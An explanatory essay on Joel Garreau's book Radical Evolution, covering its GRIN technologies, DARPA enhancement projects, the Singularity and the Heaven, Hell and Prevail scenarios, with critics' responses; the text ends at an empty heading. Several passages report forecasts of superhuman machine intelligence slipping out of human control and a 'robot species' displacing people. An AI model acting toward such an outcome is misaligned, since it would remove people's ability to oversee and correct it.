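# Joel Garreau's Radical Evolution and its Heaven, Hell and Prevail scenarios

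## What is Radical Evolution, and what does it claim?

*Radical Evolution* is a nonfiction book by the American journalist Joel Garreau, which Doubleday published in 2005. It is about technologies that could alter human minds and bodies. Garreau argues that these technologies are improving at an accelerating rate and may change human nature within the lifetime of the book's first readers. He describes three futures that might follow, which he calls Heaven, Hell and Prevail.

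Garreau, born in 1948, was a reporter and editor at *The Washington Post* for many years. His earlier books were about places. According to his website, The Garreau Group, *The Nine Nations of North America* (1981) treated the continent as nine civilizations or economies whose boundaries have little to do with political borders. *Edge City* (1991) described more than 180 new commercial centers that had grown up around the car, the jet and the networked computer. Garreau was also a long-time member of Global Business Network, a scenario-planning firm, and *Radical Evolution* takes much of its form from that firm's method.

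### The puzzle of the 1990s

The book began with Garreau's puzzlement that new technology seemed to have caused so little social upheaval. In its prologue, *The Future of Human Nature*, he recalls that people in the late 1990s were arguing over whether the Internet and the spread of microprocessors were the biggest thing since the printing press or since fire. Yet the news of the decade was, in his phrase, "peace, prosperity and Monica." He expected more because of what had followed the railroad and the telegraph. They forced businesses to manage whole continents, which family firms could not do, so steeply hierarchical corporations took their place, and Marxism arose in reaction. Garreau therefore asked where the new Marxists were.

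Garreau's first answer was that culture lags behind technology. The 1950s brought nuclear missiles, television and mainframe computers but were socially dull. The upheaval came in the 1960s, with help from the Pill, synthetic psychedelics and the transistor. He sees the same sequence in the frivolous twenties and the turbulent thirties. If the pattern holds, upheaval should follow the quiet nineties. Two pairs of decades picked in hindsight are thin support for a law of history, and the Depression, as well as radio, disrupted the thirties.

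Garreau's other answer changed the subject of the book from computers to people altering themselves. He decided that computers were tools in this story, as lenses were in Galileo's.

### Four technologies, turned inward

Garreau calls the technologies that make this possible GRIN, for genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology. His example from genetics is a strain of muscular "mighty mice" at the University of Pennsylvania. Athletes and coaches soon called the mice's creators to ask for the same treatment. His example from robotics is a powered exoskeleton at the University of California at Berkeley, in which a soldier could carry 180 pounds as if it were 4.4. He illustrates information technology with the microprocessor, noting that a Honda Accord by then had more microprocessors than lightbulbs.

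Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of the nanometer, which the book describes as the length of five carbon atoms in a row (quoted in Thompson, 2007, *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present*). Garreau's example is a $3.7 billion research bill that President Bush signed in 2003, which could lead to medical robots that travel the bloodstream and eat cancer or fat cells. These robots were only a hoped-for result of the funding, whereas the mice were alive and the suit was a working prototype.

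Garreau treats the four GRIN technologies as one group because each speeds up the others, and he thinks that together they shift human effort from changing our environment to changing ourselves. Fire, clothing, farming, cities, telephones and airplanes all acted on the environment, while the GRIN technologies act on memory, metabolism, personality and offspring. Antibiotics don't fit this division neatly, since he groups them with the outward technologies because they keep microbes at bay, yet they work inside the body. The distinction still holds if it is about purpose, because older medicine was mostly meant to restore a normal body and the new technologies are meant to exceed one.

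### The evidence from DARPA

Garreau's main evidence that serious people were attempting this comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research. President Eisenhower created it after Sputnik, and its early computer network, the Arpanet, grew into the Internet. Garreau puts its public budget at about $3 billion a year in his chapter on the agency, *Be All You Can Be*. It had no laboratories, so about 140 managers chose and funded outside researchers, mostly in universities and industry. The Defense Sciences Office handled human enhancement under Michael Goldblatt, whose daughter Gina has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair.

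The office's showpiece was an owl monkey named Belle, at Duke University. Belle had learned to move a joystick left or right to match a light, with a drop of juice as the reward. Researchers placed probes thinner than sewing thread beside individual neurons in her motor cortex, the part of the brain that plans movement. They fed the signals to two computers, one in the next room and one 600 miles away at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, each controlling a robotic arm. When the researchers disconnected the joystick, Garreau reports, Belle went on playing by thought alone, and both arms copied the movements her own arm would have made. He calls her telekinetic, although the signals travelled over wires and the Internet. The experiment is also his best illustration of how the fields advance one another, since it needed neuroscience, computing and robotics.

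The "metabolically dominant soldier" was the project of Joe Bielitzki, a triathlete in his fifties. Special Forces soldiers burn 6,000 to 7,000 calories in a 14-hour day. If they worked around the clock, they would need 12,000, which he calculated as one field ration plus 46 PowerBars, more than anyone can eat or carry. Bielitzki wanted to change the number and efficiency of the mitochondria, the structures that produce a cell's energy, so that muscles could run on stored fat and a soldier could go three to five days without eating. He was confident that he could get someone trained to do 80 pull-ups to do 300.

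Other managers wanted a soldier who could make good decisions through a week without sleep, and a "pain vaccine" that would block intense pain within ten seconds and last 30 days. The exoskeleton they envisioned was more ambitious than the Berkeley prototype. It would sense the wearer's muscle movements and amplify them enough to carry a 500-pound pack. One manager, Alan Rudolph, hoped that brain signals like Belle's might one day steer it.

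The DARPA chapter is good evidence of what the agency intended and funded, but much weaker evidence of which technologies would arrive. *Former journalist who embedded with DARPA delivers 'Radical Evolution' seminar* (Bassett, 2016), written for the US Army, describes Garreau as reporting from inside the agency, and much of his material is managers describing their own projects. Some details are also inconsistent. The prologue attributes the goal of sprinting for 15 minutes on one breath to the dominant-soldier program, while the DARPA chapter attributes it to a different program, Metabolic Engineering. Garreau himself says that not all the projects will work, because the agency deliberately funds ideas that others think too risky.

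The people involved did not agree that they were changing human nature, either. Bielitzki thought it "doesn't change very much." Gina Goldblatt, asked about a brain implant, said that her cerebral palsy was part of her and always would be. When Garreau asked her father whether he would fundamentally alter human nature to save her, Goldblatt paused and said that this "would be an unintended consequence."

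### Three hypotheses, and the Curve

The prologue lists three hypotheses that, Garreau says, the people in the book are testing:

- We are riding a curve of exponential change.
- The change is unprecedented in human history.
- It is transforming human nature.

These claims need different kinds of support. Engineers can measure exponential growth in a particular technology. Historians would have to judge whether the change is unprecedented, and whether it transforms human nature depends on what one thinks human nature is, as Bielitzki's answer shows. Someone could accept the exponential growth and reject the other claims.

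Garreau calls the exponential change the Curve. He models it on Moore's Law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who noticed that the number of transistors a dollar could buy was doubling every year. The law is usually stated as computing power doubling every 18 months. At that rate, computing power doubles ten times in 15 years, growing by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Over 30 years, it grows by a factor of more than a million.

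In *Get Smart*, a later essay in The Wilson Quarterly, Garreau compares such growth to a staircase on which each step is as tall as all the previous steps together. This is approximately right, since 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 is 15 and the next step is 16. Because each doubling adds about as much as everything before it, people who extrapolate from experience tend to underestimate an exponential process.

This leads to one of the book's most striking claims, that the last 20 years are a guide to at most the next eight. Garreau attributes the claim to unnamed others and does not show the calculation in the prologue, but one can reconstruct it. If the overall pace of change doubles every ten years, the last 20 years contain about 10.8 years' worth of change at today's pace, because change was slower then. The next eight would contain about 10.7, roughly the same amount, because change will be faster.

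If the pace of change doubled every 18 months, the answer would be about a year and a half, so the figure of eight years does not follow from Moore's Law, although the later essay sets the two side by side. The prologue adds that "by the same arithmetic" the last 50 years are a guide to the next 14. If the pace doubled every decade, the last 50 years would match just under the next ten. To get 14, the pace would have to double only about every 15 years. There is also no agreed unit for "change" in general. The numbers are best read as illustrations of what acceleration would mean.

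In passages that Thompson quotes, Garreau extends the Curve beyond chips and back through evolution. He counts billions of years before multicellular life, 1,800 years from the Roman Empire to the Industrial Age, 169 from there to the moon landing, and 20 from the moon landing to the Information Age. These intervals shrink, but such a list would probably bunch up toward the present anyway, because the author chooses the milestones and recent events are easier to tell apart than remote ones.

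### The Singularity

If the Curve continues, it may lead to the Singularity, a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence improves itself faster than people can follow. The book takes the idea from Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) describes four ways it could happen: computers that "wake up," large networks that do so together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge wrote that he would "be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

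The British mathematician I. J. Good described this mechanism in the 1960s, before Vinge's essay. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design machines better than they could. Its successors would be better still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vinge called the event a singularity because people would have to discard their existing models of the world. He noted that John von Neumann had used the same word in the 1950s, though apparently about ordinary technological progress. Vinge did not think governments could prevent the Singularity, because every advance in automation gives an advantage to whoever adopts it first.

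Garreau uses the word "Singularity" more loosely than Vinge. For Garreau it is also "a metaphor for mind-boggling social change," whereas Vinge held that it essentially meant superhuman intelligence and that technical riches alone would not count. Vinge was also less certain than his reputation suggests. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), notes for a lecture in the year Garreau's book came out, he considered how the Singularity might fail to happen. Perhaps the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. The logarithm of an exponential curve is a straight line, so in that case computers could keep doubling in power while their usefulness grew only by equal steps.

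### The Enhanced, the Naturals and the Rest

Two of Vinge's four routes involve enhancing human beings, and these are closest to Garreau's concern. If people can buy better memories and bodies, not everyone will. Garreau imagines a scene at a law school 15 years in the future and uses it to divide the population into three classes. The Enhanced take the new technologies. The Naturals could afford them but refuse, much as vegetarians refuse meat. The Rest lack the money or education to consider them, and fall further and further behind.

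The division matters to his argument because he thinks law assumes a human nature that everyone shares. Could a Natural, for example, give informed consent to a relationship with someone whose mind she cannot understand? He says more than one kind of human last lived on earth at the same time 25,000 or 50,000 years ago, depending on how one reads the fossils, and he suggests that this may soon be true again.

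### How the scenarios work

Garreau insists that the law-school scene is a scenario, not a prediction. He uses the word in a sense that comes from business strategy, where planners write several plausible stories about the future to find out what they have been taking for granted. Penguin Random House's page for *The Art of the Long View*, a well-known handbook on the technique by Global Business Network co-founder Peter Schwartz, traces the method to the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Garreau gives a practical test in a later chapter, *Prevail*. When someone in the room says "Oh, that can't happen," the group has probably found an unexamined assumption. The assumption may still be correct. The participants then ask why they believe it, what they would see first if it were failing, and what they would do.

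The summary that closes that chapter lists predetermined elements, which will hold however events turn out, and critical uncertainties, such as whether the Curve will keep accelerating smoothly or could slow, stop or reverse. It also gives early warning signs, observable events that would suggest a given scenario is beginning. One sign for Prevail is that Moore's Law runs into physical limits and stops being a reliable guide.

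Garreau warns that it is "dangerously wrong" to assign probabilities to scenarios and then ignore the unlikely ones, and he cites Pearl Harbor as an improbable event with enormous effects. The danger comes mainly from ignoring the unlikely scenarios, since a planner who gave a catastrophe one chance in fifty could still decide to prepare for it. Without probabilities, readers cannot score the scenarios as they would a forecast, especially since Garreau expects the real future to combine elements of them all. They can check only the warning signs and a few dated claims against events.

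The book's prologue names three scenarios, though the reviewer in Scientific American's *The Future of Humankind* pointed out that the Curve and the Singularity also appear as scenarios of their own, and that it is unclear whether Garreau means all of them as separate possibilities. In the Heaven scenario, which he builds around the inventor Ray Kurzweil, something far grander rapidly replaces humanity within the next two generations. In the Hell scenario, whose main voice is Bill Joy, the former chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, humanity meets a catastrophic end in the next 25 years or so. In the Prevail scenario, for which he turns to the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, people shape what the technologies do to them, with many setbacks and over no set time span.

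## What happens in the Heaven and Hell scenarios?

Heaven and Hell both begin with the Curve carrying the GRIN technologies far beyond what people have known. In Heaven, this brings what Garreau calls "almost unimaginably good things." In the definition Scientific American quotes, these include an end to disease and poverty, and more "beauty, wisdom, love, truth and peace." They come about largely without anyone directing them. In Hell, the same technologies destroy much or all of humanity or the biosphere.

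### From faster computers to longer lives

Ray Kurzweil, Garreau's main advocate of the Heaven scenario, invented the flatbed scanner and a machine that turns text into speech. Thompson notes that he planned to live for a thousand years. His argument begins with the price of computing. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) compared 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how much speed $1,000 could buy. That speed doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

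Moore's Law describes only the last part of this record, the age of the integrated circuit, and Kurzweil expected the law to end by 2019. This did not worry him, because mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors had each improved until they reached their limits, and each time another technology took over. He thought progress accelerated because engineers use each generation of tools to design the next, and because success attracts money, which speeds up progress further. The record is good evidence of a long trend in computing, but it doesn't guarantee that a successor will be ready whenever a technology reaches its limits.

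Kurzweil then applied the pattern to technology as a whole, whose rate of progress he thought was doubling every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The total is 20,460 years if the first decade runs at twice that rate, the second at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800 years.

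Kurzweil extends this growth beyond computers. In his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he held that many kinds of information-based technology were roughly doubling in power for their price every year. Biology becomes one of these technologies once researchers can read and rewrite genes as information, and nanotechnology would bring the same control to physical objects. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) therefore treats genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as overlapping revolutions, with robotics chiefly meaning machine intelligence at or above the human level.

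Thompson summarizes concrete examples from Garreau's book. Genetic engineers might give a child an extra pair of chromosomes as a standard carrier for added genes. Parents could choose the latest version, and later generations could switch it off. Tiny medical robots might also patrol the bloodstream for early signs of disease.

After that, machines design better machines. Kurzweil expected hardware to reach the brain's computing capacity first, and in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that a $1,000 computer would do so by about 2020. Researchers would get the software by scanning the brain in detail and copying its methods. By 2005 he was predicting human-level machine intelligence in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045.

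To show what self-improvement could mean, the 2001 essay imagines a thousand scientists who are a thousand times more intelligent than today's and work a thousand times faster. A year for them would be like a millennium. If they made themselves a million times faster, an hour would bring a century of progress. The arithmetic is right, since a million hours is about 114 years, but it accounts only for the speed of thought. Scientists also have to run experiments and build things, and thinking faster does not make a clinical trial finish sooner.

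Another difficulty is that software was improving more slowly than hardware, as Kurzweil conceded. Garreau reports his estimate that the value of software doubled every six years. At that rate it grows 32-fold in 30 years, while computing speed that doubles every year grows about a billionfold. Much of the argument therefore depends on the plan to copy the brain.

In the last step, people merge with the machines. They live to 150 or well beyond, and perhaps stop dying, as technology takes over more of the work of the body and brain. Kurzweil expected the nonbiological part of civilization's intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by the end of the century. But he insisted that this civilization would still be human, because its new minds would derive from human ones. Garreau describes the same outcome as humanity being replaced by something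 grander. Faster computers cannot settle who is right, because that depends on whether a person who gradually changes into something else has survived.

Some people would refuse to merge. Kurzweil thought superhuman intelligences would seem to them like "transcendent servants" and would need only a trivial part of their power to meet these people's needs. The unenhanced would then depend on the goodwill of minds they could not understand.

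One of Garreau's early warning signs for Heaven, quoted in Scientific American, is that the phrase "The Singularity" enters common usage. This would show that the idea had become popular, but people also talk about things that never happen, and the phrase could spread just as easily among those who expected Hell.

### Why Joy was afraid

Bill Joy took Kurzweil's forecasts seriously, and they frightened him. His unease began in 1998, when Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before publication. He responded with a long essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us," in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. Garreau covered the essay in a *Washington Post* article, which *Are we awake yet?* (Atlee, 2000) reprinted. Joy told Garreau he meant the warning to recall Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. In the article, the danger was "something like extinction"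 within two generations, a longer span than in the book's Hell scenario.

Joy's argument depends on self-replication. A bomb explodes only once, but something that copies itself can keep spreading after a single release. Joy compared recalling it to eradicating every mosquito, because mosquitoes are everywhere, they breed, and those that survive one attack may be immune to the next. He feared that an engineered organism or a tiny machine could spread through the physical world the way a recent attack had spread through computer networks and shut down major websites.

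He also thought that far more people could do it. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large installations, so in practice building them takes a government. Joy believed that the new technologies would require mostly knowledge and easily obtained equipment, so the danger would come more from "rogue individuals" than from rogue states. He described the risk as "one crazy person doing something very bad." Together, these points imply that the harm an attacker could do would no longer depend on the attacker's size.

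Besides malicious use, Joy worried that researchers and companies have little reason to consider where the whole series of advances leads, because each one looks beneficial and profitable by itself. He also thought that once someone had built an intelligent robot, it was "only a small step to a robot species" that might displace people.

Governments can guard uranium, but guarding materials does little good if a weapon's main ingredient is knowledge. Joy therefore proposed relinquishment, giving up dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge." Markoff (2000) reported that Joy was asking scientists and engineers to rethink their ethical standards and step back from work that might threaten the species. Joy was much less clear about how to make this happen. When Garreau asked how he would personally stop the process, Joy began to talk about Sun's record as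 an ethical innovator and then gave up, saying, "I'm trailing off here."

Kurzweil defended Joy's claim that the danger was feasible. When a Nobel laureate on a panel dismissed self-replicating nanotechnology as a hundred years away, Kurzweil replied that progress was accelerating, so a hundred years' worth would take only 25 years. But he objected to Joy's remedy of giving up whole fields, because that would also mean giving up treatments for cancer and other diseases. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, which gives up particular dangerous capabilities, together with work on defenses. Max More, a philosopher who favored human enhancement, was harsher in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), calling Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic.

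Kurzweil's narrower version gives up less and would be easier to negotiate. But if Joy was right that one person could cause a catastrophe, even a narrow ban fails when one capable person ignores it, so Joy's description of the threat also counts against his own solution.

### Gray goo

The best-known image of such a catastrophe is "gray goo," a mass of runaway nanomachines that turn the living world into copies of themselves. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, introduced the term in *Engines of Creation* (1986). In one example, he imagined a machine that copies itself in 1,000 seconds, as does each of its copies. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion machines. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they had not run out of raw materials long before. Drexler meant the example to include that limit, but elsewhere in the book he warned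 that hardy replicators able to feed on almost anything could reduce the biosphere to dust in days.

In 2004 Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo", because the fear it aroused was interfering with ordinary nanotechnology research, which involved no self-copying machines. That year he and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that free-living replicators would be needlessly complex and inefficient, and that desktop factories with specialized machines fixed in place could do the manufacturing instead.

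This makes an industrial accident much less likely, since nobody would have a commercial reason to build the dangerous kind of machine, but somebody might still build one as a weapon. Joy's argument would also hold without nanomachines, because viruses and bacteria already copy themselves.

### The missing brakes

Joy had written that humanity was entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes." In *Don't Count Society Out*, John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a scholar of information and society, replied that Joy had described the technology well but could not find the brakes because he had left out nearly all of the society around it (Brown and Duguid, 2001).

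They called this tunnel vision, and nuclear power was their main example. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted household uranium supplies and cars with reactors the size of a typewriter. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but there were only about 100. Engineering problems, costs, protests and regulation got in the way. Genetically modified food seemed just as unstoppable in the late 1990s, until regulators, farmers and consumers turned against it. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified corn, then faced hundreds of millions of dollars in costs when the corn contaminated other supplies.

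Brown and Duguid also challenged Joy on self-replication, arguing that nothing copies itself without a suitable environment. An invasive seaweed was spreading off France and California because it had found a good habitat with no predators. Artificial replicators would be much more fragile, and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle distinguished them from living things by their need for carefully controlled surroundings. People can also change an environment to stop something from spreading, as they have done with sanitation and disease tracking. Thomas Malthus had made a similar mistake about human reproduction, projecting that population would grow 256-fold by 2000. It grew about sixfold, and food production kept up.

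These examples are good evidence against the claim that a technology's future is inevitable, but they do less to rule out a catastrophe. The public can restrain nuclear utilities and seed companies because they need permits, investors and customers, whereas Joy's lone attacker needs none of these. Brown and Duguid answered that laboratories belong to networks in which people watch one another. In a note, however, they accepted that someone cut off from such networks could pose a significant threat, though "hardly to society as a whole." They also observed that a virus that is too efficient destroys its own habitat by killing its host, but this offers little protection against an engineered virus that spreads before its victims fall ill.

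Their technical reassurance about robots is now outdated. They thought computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language and learning abilities of a five-year-old, a judgment that language models have since made obsolete. They also cited a robotics conference in 2000 where experts rated the possibility that robots would displace human beings at zero on a scale of zero to five.

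Brown and Duguid's argument about institutions does not depend on that judgment. Americans responded to the upheavals of industrialization with antitrust law and a wave of new civic organizations, and governments created new agencies to deal with nuclear power. Brown and Duguid wanted similar inventiveness, whereas Joy relied on individual scientists to refuse dangerous work. They hoped his warning would prompt people to act and so help prove him wrong.

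### Extinction and dignity

Garreau's Hell chapter also includes people whose fears are quite different from Joy's. Of these, the astronomer Martin Rees is the closest to Joy. According to Scientific American, Rees gave civilization a 50-50 chance of reaching the twenty-second century, citing threats such as unleashed viruses, environmental disaster and gray goo. His claim still differs from Joy's, because civilization could collapse without the species dying out.

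Leon Kass, who chaired President Bush's Council on Bioethics, worried that pursuing technological mastery could undermine human dignity. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights rest on a shared human nature, which biotechnology might alter. On these views, people could lose something that made their lives human or made them one another's equals even if there were no accident or attack, the technologies worked as intended, and people lived long, healthy lives.

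For Kass and Fukuyama, much of Kurzweil's Heaven would already be a kind of Hell. Better vaccines and safer laboratories would reduce the danger that Joy described, but even a perfectly safe enhancement would still face the objection about dignity. Scientific American's reviewer complained that Garreau should have separated these concerns more clearly.

The warning sign for Hell quoted in the same review is that "almost unimaginably bad things are happening," destroying large parts of humanity or the biosphere at an accelerating pace. This covers extinction but not a gradual loss of dignity. Even for extinction, the sign would appear very late, when the catastrophe was already well under way.

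### A future that nobody chooses

The Heaven and Hell scenarios differ in whether the outcome is good, but in both it follows from the Curve. Garreau says they share a hidden assumption that enough logic and evidence will let someone reliably project human destiny. He associates this with technological determinism, the view that technology drives history and human choice makes little difference. Thompson likewise reads both futures as an unstoppable extension of evolution that works like a force of nature.

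Brown and Duguid had made much the same diagnosis four years before Garreau's book. They argued that public opinion could swing so quickly from euphoria to gloom because optimists and pessimists both extrapolated from the technology and then decided whether they liked the result.

Kurzweil's words support this reading. He wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control," and that people would lose the illusion of having a hand "on the plug." But he wanted researchers to prepare defenses and give up some dangerous capabilities, which assumes that their decisions matter. Joy fits the description even less well. He thought the last chance to take control was approaching, and he asked scientists to use it.

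## What is the Prevail scenario, and what did reviewers make of the book?

Prevail is the scenario in which people shape what technology does to them. Garreau took the name from William Faulkner's 1950 Nobel Prize speech, where Faulkner declined to accept the end of man and predicted that humanity would prevail. Garreau says there are unlimited versions of this future. In his chapter he follows one of the better-articulated ones, that of Jaron Lanier, the computer scientist and composer who named virtual reality.

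### The four principles

Garreau bases every version of Prevail on two principles. The first is that people have an uncanny history of muddling through to improbable futures, even ones that historical forces seemed to rule out. The second is that they manage this because ordinary people facing overwhelming odds rise to the occasion when it is the right thing to do. His example is Britain's defiance of Nazi Germany.

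Lanier adds two more:

- Even if technology advances exponentially, people can creatively shape its effects on human nature and society, in largely unpredictable ways.
- The key measure of success is the growing intensity of links between people. Any transcendence will come from many people changing together, and no individual will achieve it by becoming a superman.

Garreau illustrates the heroism of ordinary people mostly with fiction. Huckleberry Finn believes he will go to hell for helping Jim escape slavery, writes a letter to betray him, and then tears it up. Hercules and Davy Crockett don't count as ordinary, because they were already larger than life before their greatest challenges. The stories make the idea clear, and their popularity suggests that people want to believe it, but they aren't evidence for it, because a novelist decides how the story ends.

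### A curve for technology, but not for people

Garreau says that Lanier, Kurzweil and Joy form a triangle, so Prevail is not a compromise between Heaven and Hell. Lanier agrees with Kurzweil that wishing will not stop radical change, and with Joy that the change could be deadly. But he would not give up the pursuit of transcendence even if he could, because he regards the expansion of human connection as the species' greatest adventure. Unlike both men, he denies that the Curve leads to a preordained result. He told Garreau that he would be disappointed if either of them turned out to be right, because the outcome would be "profoundly dull and unheroic."

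Lanier accepts Moore's Law, though he doubted that software would keep up with it. His main claim is that exponential growth in machines does not produce exponential growth in their effects on society. Chips keep getting cheaper, for example, but he doubts that this is making people smarter.

Garreau supports him with a collection of failed forecasts. In 1950 *Popular Mechanics* predicted that by 2000 people would clean their houses with a hose, eat food made from sawdust and commute by family helicopter. Garreau also groups such failures by cause. Robotic maids were more complicated than they sounded, hotels in orbit were never worth the cost, and offices kept using paper because inventors had misunderstood how people behave. But the same magazine article correctly predicted the fax machine, and anyone can assemble a list of failures by leaving out the successes. The examples show that inventions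 often don't have the effects people expect, but not that those effects never accelerate.

Lanier also argues that a graph of computing power cannot represent the future of human nature. Engineers can count transistors because a chip is a closed system with fixed boundaries, but nobody has a unit for creativity or for the sophistication of the U.S. Constitution. This is a good objection to inferring social change directly from Moore's Law. But it also makes his own claim hard to test, because without a unit for social change nobody can show that it isn't accelerating.

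Lanier's picture of the alternative comes from *Finite and Infinite Games* (1986) by James Carse, a scholar of religion. Carse distinguishes finite games, which people play within the rules to win, from infinite games, which they play to keep the game going, so they welcome surprises and play with the rules themselves. Lanier counts "life, liberty, and the pursuit of happiness" as an infinite game. A future that people keep inventing never arrives at the Singularity, which he calls a "profoundly uncreative" idea.

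### People who fit themselves to machines

Lanier was less worried about enhancement than about people simplifying themselves to suit computers. People are more flexible than machines, so when a company installs a new system, its users usually change more than the technology does. Garreau objected that airline reservation lines had become amazingly sophisticated. Lanier replied that callers learn which few questions and words the machine can handle, and dumb themselves down to match. Similarly, people arrange their finances to get a better score from a credit-rating program, and students learn which answers a testing machine will mark as correct.

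He did not think this was "particularly dangerous yet," but he was more afraid of a society that gradually drained its own life of meaning than of a brain chip that made somebody eccentric.

The credit rating example has aged better than the phone line one. Language models have largely fixed the phone line's small vocabulary, but a borrower still has to meet the machine's criteria for a good borrower, however advanced the software is.

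### Three ramps of progress

Lanier thinks of progress as a set of ramps, using that word because he does not assume they rise exponentially. The technical ramp runs from fire and the wheel through the steam engine and beyond. The moral ramp begins with the Ten Commandments, and Garreau jokingly extends it to Martha Stewart's criminal conviction. The ramp of connection runs from spoken language through writing, drama, printing and the telephone to the Internet.

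Lanier distrusts the technical ramp as a measure of progress because it treats what matters about people as something a computer could encode. He believes moral progress is real, but he sees dangers in making it the goal. People draw what he calls a circle of empathy around those they care about, and widening it takes energy. Someone who refused to harm bacteria, or the bugs in flour, would starve. The founder of a utopia in which everyone must love the same good is also claiming "I know what is good," and that can lead to holy wars.

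The ramp of connection requires only that people understand one another better while remaining different. Lanier traced his interest in connection to his childhood in New Mexico, where his mother died when he was nine and he had almost no friends. He described all his later work as a search for "the connection I lost."

Lanier's best evidence that this ramp can still rise is writing. People had modern brains long before anyone wrote, so a baby from that time would grow up today to be like anyone else. Writing must therefore have drawn on an existing capacity, and he thinks computers may draw on others. A small child can be all-powerful in a private fantasy or accept being weak in a real world with other people, but in a shared virtual world, a child who imagines a giant sapphire giraffe can show it to a friend. Lanier's model for what might come later is the giant cuttlefish, which communicates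 partly through moving patterns on its skin, and he wanted wings that could do the same.

Garreau asked Lanier whether a Natural could connect with an Enhanced person who had such wings. Lanier thought so, if the winged person had something worth showing. If she could display only reruns of *Gilligan's Island*, he would not want to know her. This is a reasonable answer about people who look strange, but it helps less with Garreau's law-school scene, where the Natural faces a mind she cannot understand.

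The chapter's main example of growing connection is "swarming," in which people with cell phones gather quickly and without a leader. Swarms helped drive President Joseph Estrada of the Philippines from office in 2001. More than a hundred women used text messages to mob Prince William in a bar. Howard Rheingold, a writer who championed swarming, acknowledged that terrorists used the same equipment to coordinate attacks. Lanier's test is whether the group behavior is interesting, and all of these could pass. Deciding which connections are worth having requires a judgment about what is good, which he wanted to avoid by rejecting the moral ramp. He also calls understanding between people "a real measurable achievement," despite having argued that the most important things about people cannot be measured.

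In *Odysseans of the Twenty-First Century*, the biologist Bradley (2007) wondered whether this kind of connection could give people the meaning they find in religion. He thought nobody would know until such connection went well beyond cell phones and iPods.

### Nine warning signs

Garreau closes the chapter with nine early warning signs that Prevail is beginning. Five of them describe deliberate restraint:

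- Resistance to the Curve has a real effect worldwide.
- People around the world come to see certain enhancement technologies as worth slowing or stopping, much as they prevented the use of nuclear weapons in the second half of the twentieth century.
- Researchers voluntarily stop working on topics they consider too dangerous.
- Researchers turn down funding for topics they consider too perilous, even at a cost to their careers.
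- Researchers turn down funding from organizations they consider too problematic, such as corporations and the military.

The other four describe technology that stalls or has little social effect:

- Technologies that seemed inevitable take much longer than expected, and predictions from the early twenty-first century begin to sound silly.
- Moore's Law stops being a reliable guide because it has hit physical limits.
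- Software cannot keep pace, so people no longer think of computing power as growing exponentially.
- Exponential change in technology has little correlation with the development of society.

These last four signs could appear without anyone having chosen anything. Transistors, for example, could reach a physical limit even if no one had shown any courage or foresight. Yet Garreau says that in Prevail, unlike Heaven and Hell, people are "picking and choosing their futures in an effective manner." He even excludes protests that only move a technology from one continent to another. A stall would therefore be evidence against Heaven or Hell arriving soon, but only the signs of restraint would be evidence for Prevail as he defines it.

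None of the nine signs concerns closer links between people, although that is Lanier's key measure of success. They also don't cover people speeding up the changes they want, which is part of Garreau's definition too. In *Remaking Ourselves*, the futurist Cascio (2006) noticed that Garreau emphasized acceleration less than restraint. Cascio, who disclosed that he knew Garreau and had advised him early in the writing, also thought the book underplayed international competition. Competition makes restraint harder, because a researcher who turns down a grant may see a rival abroad do the work anyway.

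### Dangers that allow no second try

Garreau expects critics to say that Prevail depends on a miracle. He writes that the mean-spirited may say it expects "a very large miracle," and the more sympathetic "many millions of small miracles." He admits that the scenario rests on a hunch and on "faith in human cussedness," but he thinks every scenario rests on unprovable assumptions.

Small miracles are more plausible when failures stay local. If a thousand towns try to manage a new technology and 900 fail, they can learn from the 100 that succeeded. But in the danger Joy describes, a single release of something that copies itself might cause a catastrophe. Every laboratory would then have to succeed every time, which is less likely when millions of successes are needed than when only a few are.

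The historical record is also weak evidence for the Prevail scenario. Garreau quotes Churchill's quip that Americans can be counted on to do the right thing after exhausting all other possibilities, but muddling through means recovering from mistakes, which is possible only if none of them is fatal. And any species that can look back on its history has survived so far. If a hundred civilizations each had an even chance of destroying themselves, about fifty would survive, and historians in all fifty could describe a record of muddling through.

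Garreau's strongest example for the Prevail scenario is nuclear weapons, since the superpowers learned to avoid a full-scale nuclear war without first fighting one. But only a few governments had those weapons, whereas Joy feared technologies that individuals could use to do great harm.

### From "Prevail" to "Transcend"

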